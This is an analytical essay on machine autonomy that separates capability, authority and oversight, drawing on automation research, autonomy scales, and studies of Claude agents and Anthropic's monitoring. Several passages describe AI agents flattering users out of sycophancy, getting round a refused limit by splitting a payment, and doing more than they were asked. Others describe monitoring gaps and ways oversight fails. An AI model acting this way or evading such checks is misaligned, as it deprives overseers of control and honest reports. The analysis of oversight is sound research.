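The obvious way to apply the model to AI is to treat the machine as the subordinate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) starts from the same principal–agent problem, in which an agent may have different aims from whoever assigned it the work. It adds that AI agents may come to act for several people or organisations whose objectives are unknown.

Part of the model then no longer fits. An invoice agent doesn't read invoices less carefully because the owner overruled it yesterday, so she doesn't need to motivate it by giving it the right to decide. Whether she should give it that right depends on how much checking costs and how far the agent's choices differ from what she wants. But her own behaviour may still affect what the agent tells her. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an AI may be reluctant to challenge a request because of sycophancy, a tendency to tell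 people what they seem to want to hear. If the owner makes her preference plain, the agent may recommend it for that reason.

The evidence supports the human half of the model better. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction from an AI, much as the principal does when her agent is good. But they gave the AI's predictions too little weight rather than simply accepting them, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it is best to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and give people the uncertain ones, along with its predictions. Most of the benefit comes from dividing the cases this way, and once they are divided, showing people the predictions adds almost nothing.

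In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Athey, Bryan and Gans model a principal who must choose whether a human subordinate or an AI gets to decide. The AI's choices are closer to what she wants, but the human can learn useful things about the options if he makes the effort. He has little reason to do so if the AI is going to decide anyway, and the better the AI is, the less he expects his work to count. When his effort matters to her, she becomes more likely to give him the decision, to invest less in making the AI reliable, and even to adopt an AI that may be biased. A firm might therefore have a good reason to withhold authority from a machine that decides better than its staff do.

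Effective authority also makes it harder to decide who should pay when something goes wrong. Aghion and Tirole describe a traditional legal argument for holding a superior responsible if she had the power to intervene and her subordinate can't afford the damages, as is the case with any software. They also report a newer view among legal specialists that liability should reflect how much real control the superior had. On that view, a parent company with two subsidiaries should bear more responsibility for each than a parent with two hundred. Applied to AI, the same view would hold an owner less responsible for each agent if she ran more than she could track than if she ran only one and read everything it did.

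## When is a machine working without oversight?

An owner can keep the right to stop her invoice agent and still be unable to stop it when it matters. To oversee a payment, someone has to receive information about it, understand that information, have enough time to act, and be able to stop the payment or recover the money. If any of these four conditions isn't met, nobody is overseeing that payment, even if the firm has assigned people to monitor the agent.

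The conditions can fail one at a time. For example, the agent might be about to send 400 euros to the wrong account. If the log shows the supplier's name and the amount but not the account number, the bookkeeper has no information about the mistake. If the log includes the account number but she has no list of correct ones, she has the information but can't tell that the number is wrong. If the system sends the correct and incorrect numbers to her phone with a cancel button two seconds before the money leaves, she lacks only time. If the warning arrives a full day ahead, she may see exactly what is wrong but have no power to cancel the payment and no way to reach anyone who does.

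Several people can meet the conditions between them. If the bookkeeper understands the payment and the owner can cancel it, that is enough, provided the bookkeeper can reach the owner in time.

### The Friday log

A review counts as oversight of an action only if it happens while the damage can still be undone. Suppose a bookkeeper checks an agent's payment log every Friday. If the agent pays a regular supplier twice on Monday night, she can ring the supplier and have the second payment taken off the next bill. If the agent instead pays a fraudster who empties the account on Tuesday, the money is gone by the time she reads the log, so her weekly review is not oversight of that payment.

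Let *w* be the wait before someone notices a mistake, *r* the time that person needs to respond, and *L* the time until nobody can reverse the payment. Oversight of the payment requires

*w* + *r* < *L*

For a mistake on Monday night, *w* is about three and a half days. If the bookkeeper needs half a day to respond, the total is four days, which is well within the month or so a friendly supplier allows but far longer than the fraudster's one day. The firm should plan for the worst case, a mistake just after she closes the log, when *w* is seven days. It could shorten *w* by having her read the log every morning, and lengthen *L* by holding any payment to an unfamiliar account for eight days.

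### Monitoring, approval and review

**Monitoring** means watching a machine while it works, **approval** means that the machine waits for a person's consent before it acts, and **review** means examining what it did afterwards. Only approval limits the machine's authority. The bookkeeper might watch every payment the agent makes, ready to cancel it. The agent would then be under constant oversight without needing anyone's approval. Approval can also limit the agent's authority without providing much oversight. The agent can't send large payments until the owner signs them, but if she signs 40 within minutes, she may not have understood any of them.

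When a machine needs a person's approval, it waits for an answer, so the person has time to decide and can stop it by refusing. But the person may know nothing about the decision. Monitoring gives people information as the machine works, though it may work too fast for them to respond. Review gives them time to think, but it may come too late to change the outcome.

The military has terms for human approval ("in the loop") and monitoring ("on the loop"), but none for reviewing actions afterwards. Under these terms, the bookkeeper is out of the loop on Monday night, even if she can recover every euro on Friday.

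### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The classic account of how oversight fails in practice is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). It considers operators in industrial plants whose work a computer has taken over, and who must now watch the computer and step in if something goes wrong. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave reasons to doubt that these operators really meet each of the four conditions, although they meet all four on paper.

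After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens. Managers traditionally made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also impossible for a person to check in real time that a computer is following its rules, because the computer can weigh more factors, and faster. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear how far to trust the operator's.

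When operators ran plants by hand, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. Skill at the controls also fades without practice, and the operator needs it most when the plant is behaving strangely.

The half-hour limit comes from vigilance research that Mackworth published in 1950, and Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own. The claim about real-time checking is also too broad for some kinds of work, because verifying an answer is sometimes much faster than finding it. A bookkeeper can't match invoices as fast as the agent does, but she can check one account number against a supplier's letter in a few seconds.

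Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested part of the argument in two experiments with 40 people, who used a simple flight simulator in half-hour sessions. In the first experiment, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored the instruments for faults, and they were supposed to catch the faults it missed. The program's reliability stayed constant for one group, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the other. After about 20 minutes, the constant group was catching about a third of the faults the program missed, compared with about four in five in the other group.

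In the second experiment, watching the instruments was the only task, and participants caught the faults the program missed very efficiently, however reliable the program was. So the people in the first experiment were probably able to spot the faults but were occupied with steering and fuel. The result doesn't contradict Bainbridge's half-hour limit, since the sessions were no longer than that. It suggests that a firm gets less oversight than it expects when it adds monitoring an agent to a job that is already full.

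Researchers call it **complacency** when someone checks an automated system less often than they should and misses a failure as a result. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that it affects experts as well as beginners. In a study the paper describes, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the job by hand.

Programs used in laboratory experiments have to fail often so that researchers have something to measure, but failures outside the laboratory can be extremely rare. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* discusses systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use, whose operators tend to underestimate the chance of an error. The experiments may therefore understate how inattentive people become.

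### Oversight that the law requires

Governments have often responded to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to be involved. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". The EU has since gone further with the human-oversight rule in its AI Act.

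Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, as when a judge decides whether to follow a computer's estimate of the risk of releasing a defendant. This is closest to what this section calls approval, so his evidence is less directly relevant to monitoring and review.

Rules against "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to satisfy without adding real oversight because, read literally, they stop applying once a person has a nominal part in the decision. This gives agencies a reason to hire someone to rubber-stamp the results. Many of these rules also give people a right to ask for human review afterwards, but someone who has lost a benefit has to know about that right and may wait a long time for an answer while the harm continues.

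Officials with real discretion don't reliably do better. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

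None of the documents that call for "meaningful" oversight defines it precisely. Green finds three requirements in them: the person must be able to overrule the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm. None of these requires that the person have enough time. Explanations are the usual way to help people understand an algorithm, but in several experiments they made people trust its recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong.

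A rule that puts a junior official in charge of catching a system's errors also makes it easier for everyone above that official to avoid responsibility. Detroit police, for example, arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the detectives were closest to the mistake but that the people who chose and sold the system were more responsible for it.

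Human oversight can work in some cases, as when staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Much of the research also concerns predictions, which are unusually hard to check. A judge can't know at a hearing whether a defendant will be arrested again, but a bookkeeper can find out whether an account number is right. Green's case against relying on human oversight is therefore strongest when people have to second-guess predictions. But the Detroit arrest shows that people can also fail at checks they are supposed to be able to make, such as comparing two faces.

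### What better design can restore

Engineers and managers can repair some of these failures. A display that shows the correct value beside the actual one, such as a supplier's usual account number next to the one on the invoice, makes a mistake easier to understand, but Bainbridge expected operators to ignore such a display if the computer hardly ever failed. She proposed using alarms to alert them instead. Alarms can fail too, so a plant may need more alarms to monitor them, and too many flashing lights confuse people. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until the fault is out of control.

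Parasuraman and colleagues' result suggests that making a machine less consistent might keep its operators alert, but Bainbridge had warned that artificially increasing the failure rate would make operators stop trusting the computer. A firm could get some of the benefit more safely by having whoever watches the agent do nothing else for a short time.

Training reduces some forms of undue deference to machines, according to the research Green reviews, but the tendency persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the results. To keep skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need practice in solving unfamiliar problems. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least experience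 on the job.

Another remedy is to ask people for a preliminary decision before showing them the algorithm's suggestion. Green cites two studies in which such prompts improved the joint result, and considers the approach promising. But if the owner has to decide on each invoice before seeing what the agent proposes, she is doing much of the work she bought the agent to do.

Checking a random sample takes less work and shows how an agent performs in general, but it is likely to miss a rare error, however serious. A bookkeeper who can't read 1,000 payments a month carefully could pick 100 at random and check each against the supplier's paperwork. If 30 of the 1,000 are wrong, as with the original agent, she has about a 96% chance of finding at least one, provided she recognises a wrong payment when she checks it. On average she will find only three of the 30, but that is enough to show that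 the agent makes mistakes. With the improved agent, which gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, her chance of finding the mistake is 10%.

When people can't react fast enough, Bainbridge thought that a plant should shut itself down automatically if stopping was simple and cheap. If a failure would develop within seconds, a reliable automatic response was necessary whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. Green draws a similar conclusion about government algorithms. Before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show in writing that it is suitable and that the proposed human oversight works, and the public should be able to reject it.

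### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

AI companies face the same difficulties with the agents they use internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which examines a model's actions without delaying them, from interventions that can block an action. In the terms used above, asynchronous monitoring is closer to review. Anthropic also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, for much the same reason that the Friday log protects only some payments.

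Part of this monitoring is automated, which raises Bainbridge's 1983 question of who notices when the alarm isn't working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the document, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a separate disclosure about agents that had access to sensitive resources and ran without restrictions or monitoring. In such a case, oversight fails at the first condition because nobody receives any information.

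Anthropic concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend. METR examined that conclusion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

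Their reassurance therefore rests on the machine's limited capability rather than on oversight. In the same way, a shopkeeper might say the till is safe because the new cashier doesn't know how to open it, which holds only until the cashier learns.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's account of its monitoring and did not test the monitoring itself. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any of it, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in the same month the company gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, which should let later reviewers check more of the evidence.

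## Can a machine have one kind of autonomy without the others?

Improving the invoice agent's accuracy did not raise its payment limit or make the bookkeeper read its log more often. If capability, authority and freedom from oversight are separate in general, every combination of them should be possible, which makes eight combinations if each is rated high or low.

| Capability for the task | Authority | Freedom from oversight | Example |
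|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | A thermostat heating an empty holiday house |
| High | High | Low | An airliner landing itself in fog while its pilots watch |
| High | Low | High | An early Mars rover following a route that people planned |
| High | Low | Low | The Space Shuttle's automatic landing system |
| Low | High | High | A landmine, if the task is to hit only enemy soldiers |
| Low | High | Low | A new invoice agent paying bills in yen while a bookkeeper watches, ready to cancel |
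| Low | Low | High | A lawn sprinkler on a timer, running in the rain while the family is away |
| Low | Low | Low | A spelling checker doing the job of an editor |

A thermostat switches the heating on and off without anyone's approval. In an occupied living room, someone who feels cold can turn up the dial before the cold does any harm, so people oversee the thermostat without really trying. If the same thermostat fails in an empty holiday house in January, nobody finds out until the pipes have burst.

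A landmine has little capability if its task is to target enemy soldiers, because it explodes under anyone heavy enough to set it off. It still has authority, since the troops who bury it let the mechanism determine when it explodes and who the victim is. Once they have moved on, it also has no oversight, because nobody can intervene. If the task were only to explode under a weight, the mine's capability would be high and it would belong in the same row as the thermostat.

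Sojourner, which landed on Mars in 1997, could steer itself, but its cautious operators made little use of this ability, according to *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007). Its successors Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, often followed routes that people on Earth had planned in detail. Radio signals took 8 to 42 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so nobody could step in quickly if a drive went wrong.

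The Space Shuttle's autopilot could fly the whole approach and landing, but commanders usually took over at about the speed of sound, according to AOPA's *No Go-Around*. *Space Shuttle autoland design* describes how the landing system took control at 10,000 feet and steered the Shuttle to touchdown. Until NASA developed the remote-control equipment that NASASpaceflight's *RCO* (2006) reports on, the system couldn't have brought an empty Shuttle home, because some of the last steps, such as lowering the landing gear, needed a person on board.

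Nobody has counted how many machines fall into each row, but some combinations are harder to sustain than others. A capable machine with little authority and no oversight is unusual, because people normally withhold authority by making the machine ask for approval, which they can refuse. The rovers ended up in that position because people gave them detailed instructions in advance and then could not reach them quickly. An owner who approves a machine's every payment without reading the requests creates much the same situation.

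People also rarely give an incompetent machine a lot of authority and then watch it closely for long, since checking every payment takes almost as much work as making it, though the arrangement suits a trial period. If nobody is watching, people still tend to withdraw the machine once they hear about its failures and bear the losses. An army that has laid a landmine may never hear about the mine's failures or bear the losses. The Shuttle's arrangement is expensive because it means paying for both an automatic system and a crew trained to do the same job, but it can last where a single failure would be a disaster.

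Many household appliances rate high in all three columns, which makes them fully autonomous in every sense. Scharre's toaster is one, at least when nobody is watching it. Such machines are mostly harmless because their tasks are so limited.

### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Bradshaw and colleagues used two dimensions instead of three. Their diagram plots self-sufficiency (a machine's ability to look after itself) on the horizontal axis and self-directedness (its freedom from outside control) on the vertical axis. Each corner of the diagram has a characteristic problem.

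| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust | Not well understood |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden | Under-reliance |

A machine with little ability and little freedom is a burden, because its operators still have to do most of the work. Over-trust means giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, and under-reliance means giving it less than it could handle. Designers try to add freedom as ability grows. Even a machine with a lot of both is not entirely safe, because people can't work well with it if they can't tell what it is doing or what it will do next. Woods calls this "strong silent automation".

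Their example of under-reliance is the early Mars rovers. NASA didn't fully trust the rovers' abilities and had a large team of engineers micromanage them, because a failure would have been so expensive. Biesiadecki and colleagues, who worked on Spirit and Opportunity at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), also give a more practical reason. Each rover's slow computer often needed two or three minutes to process one pair of images. A rover could cover up to 124 metres an hour on a route that people had planned, but only 10 to 36 when it looked for obstacles itself. It usually had enough energy for no more than two hours of driving a day, so it got further by following a planned route when people could see that the ground was safe.

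Planning the drives on Earth took hours, up to ten for a single drive in the first months. When the Mars rover Spirit had to cross a crater rim into ground that nobody had seen, the team let it navigate on its own. So holding back a capable machine isn't always a mistake, and "under-reliance" is too harsh a term for some of what NASA did.

A bigger problem with the diagram is that self-directedness covers both what a machine may decide and whether anyone can stop it. The airliner in fog belongs on the right because it can land. It belongs at the top if self-directedness means permission to land without asking, but at the bottom if the term means that nobody outside can take control, since the pilots can take over at any moment.

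The landmine and the invoice agent that pays in yen are both classed as "over-trust", although a bookkeeper can cancel a payment and nobody can undo an explosion. Bradshaw and colleagues mention two ways to limit self-directedness. A person can take control by hand, which is oversight, or an automatic rule can block harmful actions, which limits the machine's authority. A firm that trusts its agent too much needs to know whether it lacks oversight or limits on authority, and a single axis for self-directedness can't show which.

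The merger matters less for Bradshaw and colleagues' purpose, which was to persuade engineers to design machines as members of a team. They also reintroduce two conditions of oversight, information and understanding, when they worry about silent machines. But they raise this worry only in the corner for capable machines, and people can also fail to understand a machine that is bad at its job.

### Anthropic's study of agent use

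Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use AI agents also merges the two senses by loosely defining autonomy as independence from human "direction and oversight". But its measures can be considered separately.

The study covers millions of interactions from two sources. Records from Claude Code contain whole sessions, but nearly all are about software. Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build products on its models, has a much wider range of uses. There, Anthropic can see only single tool calls, such as one search or one file edit, and can't link them into sessions. Claude classified much of the material because privacy constraints prevented staff from reading it.

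| Measure | Result | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest turns in Claude Code | Under 25 minutes in October 2025, over 45 in January 2026 | Mainly authority in use, mixed with capability |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% among new users, over 40% by 750 sessions | Authority |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% among new users, about 9% among experienced ones | Oversight in use |
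| Tool calls on the API with some human involvement | 87% for the simplest goals, 67% for complex ones | Authority and oversight together |
| Success on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff | Doubled from August to December | Capability |

A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Only one turn in a thousand exceeds 45 minutes, and the median turn takes about 45 seconds. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because Claude Code's user base doubled and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Turn length can mislead as a measure of capability, since a better model may finish the same job sooner. It also doesn't measure oversight, because a programmer may watch all of a 45-minute turn or none of it.

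Automatic approval is a clearer measure, since the user has given Claude permission to act without asking. Interruptions show that someone was paying attention at least some of the time. Anthropic interprets the rise in both as a change in how users oversee Claude, with new users checking each step beforehand and experienced users letting Claude work and stepping in when necessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also interprets the study as evidence that oversight changes form rather than disappearing.

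That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more often because they attempt harder tasks. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study can't show whether oversight held up, because it doesn't have figures for how many serious mistakes Claude made or what share of them users caught in time.

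Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic counts this as a kind of oversight, but it helps only when Claude has doubts, and an agent that is confident about a wrong account number has no reason to ask.

The 87% and 67% figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The second figure may be lower because approving every step of a long task is impractical. But Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review the results later. The study also covers only one company's models, mostly in software, where people can run the result to see if it works. Lawyers and doctors may need much longer to check an agent's output, and might be slower to stop approving each step.

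Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models are capable of more autonomy than people give them the authority to exercise. The best evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily between model releases. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session also fell from 5.4 to 3.3 as success on the hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic also compares Claude's longest turns, then about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours of human work. Anthropic warns, with good reason, that the figures aren't directly comparable. If Claude worked seven times as fast as a person, it would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, which would close the gap. Users may also be right to closely supervise a model that fails half the time on tasks that long. Claude could probably handle more autonomy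 than users give it on some tasks, but these figures can't show how much more or whether users are wrong to hold back.

### How the three influence one another

None of the three kinds of autonomy implies another, but a change in one often causes a change in the others. In the most familiar case, a machine does well, people come to trust it and they allow it to do more. NASA's Mars rovers are an example. Sojourner had to stop every 13 centimetres to examine the ground, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023), whereas Perseverance, which landed in 2021, has a second computer for images and can plan as it drives. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that its navigation system assessed 88% of the 17.7 kilometres it covered in its first Martian year. The previous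 record for distance assessed this way was 2.4 kilometres, which Opportunity took 14 years to reach. In 2023 the team sent Perseverance straight through a dense boulder field to save weeks of driving around it. Trust was only part of the reason operators let the rover do more, because better equipment had also removed the delays that made them prefer their own routes.

The same link can keep a machine's authority low. NASA's *Space Shuttle Automatic Landing Capabilities* (2003), a 1992 entry in the agency's file of lessons learned, notes that the landing system had never been fully tested in flight. Without permission to complete a landing, the system couldn't build the record that might have justified giving it permission. On the Shuttle's third flight, the commander left the automatic system on until a planned takeover at 125 feet. The Shuttle was on course, but the pilot had difficulty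 getting "into the loop" and the situation became uncomfortable. Giving the machine authority until the last moment had made it harder for the crew to intervene, even though they were on board and watching.

People can also widen a machine's authority without trusting it more. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers handle agents' requests for permission, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and linked 80 of them to automatic approval. Since all the reports describe trouble, they can't show how often automatic approval leads to it. Some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

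Giving an agent more authority usually means more work for whoever checks it. Suppose the bookkeeper has two hours a week to review the agent's 240 payments, or 30 seconds for each. If the owner lets the agent make four times as many payments and the bookkeeper's hours stay the same, that falls to seven and a half seconds. The owner meant only to widen the agent's authority, but she has also reduced oversight of it.

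Reviewers of computer code seem to become more lenient as they see more of an agent's work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed software changes proposed by AI agents. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of their reviews. The changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes fell over the same period. The calendar date made little difference once the analysis accounted for reviewers' experience, which counts against the idea that the agents had simply improved. Some reviewers may have learned to give agents better instructions, and about a third did not become more approving with experience. A higher approval rate also does not prove that reviewers read less carefully. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that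 an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

Weaker checking could then increase the owner's trust. If the agent gets three payments in every 100 wrong and the bookkeeper finds all three, the agent appears to be right 97% of the time. If the bookkeeper is in a hurry and finds only one, the agent appears to be right 99% of the time, and the owner may raise the limit again even though the agent hasn't improved. The higher limit would give the bookkeeper even more to check.

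A more capable agent can also do more under the same permissions. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the workspace they were given but did more than they were asked to do. When a user refuses a request, agents tend to look for another way to reach the goal. For example, an invoice agent with a 500-euro limit might pay a 900-euro bill in two payments. A less capable agent with the same limit would stop and wait for the owner.

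The three are therefore logically distinct but causally linked, and an organisation that wants to give a machine more authority without losing oversight usually has to plan for it. JPL did so in December 2025, when an AI model chose the route for two of Perseverance's drives, a job human planners had done for 28 years. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars.

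## Do the usual scales and legal definitions keep the meanings apart?

When organisations set a machine's authority and plan its oversight, they usually pick a level from a published scale or check whether the machine fits a legal definition. Most of these scales and definitions combine at least two of the three meanings, so machines with the same label can differ in what they may decide and whether anyone can stop them.

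### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles. It lists ten ways to divide the work between an operator and a computer. The table is long, and most people know the scale from a condensed version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

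| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person |
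| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

From level 1 to level 4, the computer does progressively more of the analysis, but the person still makes the decision and carries it out. At level 5, the computer can act once the person agrees. At level 6, it acts unless the person objects. The difference matters most when nobody responds. If the owner of the invoice firm falls asleep at her desk, an agent at level 6 will pay all the invoices, while one at level 5 will wait for her approval.

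Level 6 is also the highest level at which the person can prevent an action. At levels 7, 8 and 9 the computer always acts without asking, so its authority stays the same and only what the person hears afterwards changes. That change affects oversight, but only one of the four conditions, information. Learning of a completed action helps only if someone can still reverse it. At level 10 the person loses both information and influence. In the 1978 wording, the computer at this level also decides whether to do the job at all, so its authority grows too.

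The scale therefore mainly measures authority at the bottom and information near the top. It suits a machine whose operators hand over the decisions before they stop hearing about them, but that isn't always the order. Suppose an agent needs its owner's approval for every payment but shows her only the amount. It would be at level 5, although she knows less about its work than someone who gets a full report from an agent at level 7. The scale also doesn't measure capability, so an agent at level 7 might get 97% of its payments right or only half.

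The invoice agent's level depends on the size of the payment. It is at level 5 for payments over 500 euros, because the owner has to approve them, and at level 8 for smaller ones, because the bookkeeper learns about them only if she opens the log.

### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the report that prompted Bradshaw and colleagues' article, recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy. One reason was that a machine can be at several levels at once. A mission consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous, and designers can assign each one to a person or to the computer. A drone might follow its route by itself while an analyst studies the video, and the division of work may change when it lands. A single level for the whole aircraft would not show how the work is divided or when that changes.

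The Board also thought that planners had misread Sheridan. He had offered a vocabulary for describing who was doing what at a given moment, but the armed services had turned it into a roadmap, with each level a harder target than the last. Engineers then aimed for the next level instead of the best combination of person and machine. The Board blamed this for brittle designs, which cope badly with surprises and need extra staff to fill the gaps.

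Instead of levels, the Board proposed that designers examine who does each piece of thinking at each rank, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, and how that division changes between take-off and landing. Designers would also look for what an improvement in one place makes worse elsewhere. The Board's example was drone surveillance. The military had planned for 20 continuous patrols, but demand rose to 85, and it was then not unusual for 170 people to support a single patrol.

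The point about several levels at once is sound, as the invoice agent shows, but the evidence that levels lead to bad designs is weaker. The Board saw the services spend time and money on competing definitions, but it didn't compare them with programmes that did without levels, and it traced the 170 people to rising demand. It also wanted the Pentagon to use more autonomy, and complained that talk of levels added to commanders' fears. Its own definition counts any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous, which joins capability to authority, so the ambiguity remains even without levels.

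Defenders of levels had already answered part of the criticism. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens rated four kinds of function separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so a system can be high on one and low on another. They presented the model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. McDaniel, in *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, also used ten levels of delegation as a design tool, and considered the higher ones more suitable for functions that are very reliable and not critical. His rule separates a function's reliability from the authority it helps to justify.

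Levels also give researchers something to test. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people worked on a simulated control task while the computer took over different parts of it. They did best when the computer carried out the actions, as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well. A simulation with thirty people can't settle how to design a cockpit, but the result is more useful to a designer than a single rating for the whole system.

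Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that without levels of autonomy, regulators would apply the same rules to an agent that follows a fixed workflow and to one that acts independently. Those rules would be needlessly strict for simple agents or dangerously lax for independent ones.

Shneiderman (2020) accepts levels of automation but objects to a single scale on which more automation always means less human control. He uses one scale for automation and another for human control, and recommends designs that are high on both. For example, an invoice agent could prepare every payment by itself and still let the owner inspect and change any of them.

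### Scales for AI agents

Lassiter and Bent's survey found that scales for AI agents measure different things. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel classify agents by the tasks they can perform. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies them by the role the AI plays. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, classifies them by the role left to the user.

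| Scale | Levels, from lowest to highest | What rises |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver, an observer | Mainly authority |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert, an agent | Authority, as capability makes it possible |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The AI can do one task, several tasks, most tasks, all tasks in certain circumstances, all tasks "without oversight or control" | Capability, while oversight falls |

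(Morris and colleagues and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also have a level zero, for no autonomy.)

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do. In their example, the model, its tools and the user's request stay the same at every level. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 1 the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2 they divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it. At level 3 the agent leads but regularly asks for direction. At level 4 it stops only when it needs something like a password or permission for an important step, and at level 5 it simply delivers the finished report.

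Feng and colleagues call level 5 "fully autonomous", yet the user can still read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. This amounts to oversight only if the user understands the logs and reaches the switch in time. A low level doesn't guarantee that a person is involved either, because Feng and colleagues count another AI as a possible user. A payment agent that takes every instruction from a scheduling program would be at level 1, even if no person was watching either of them.

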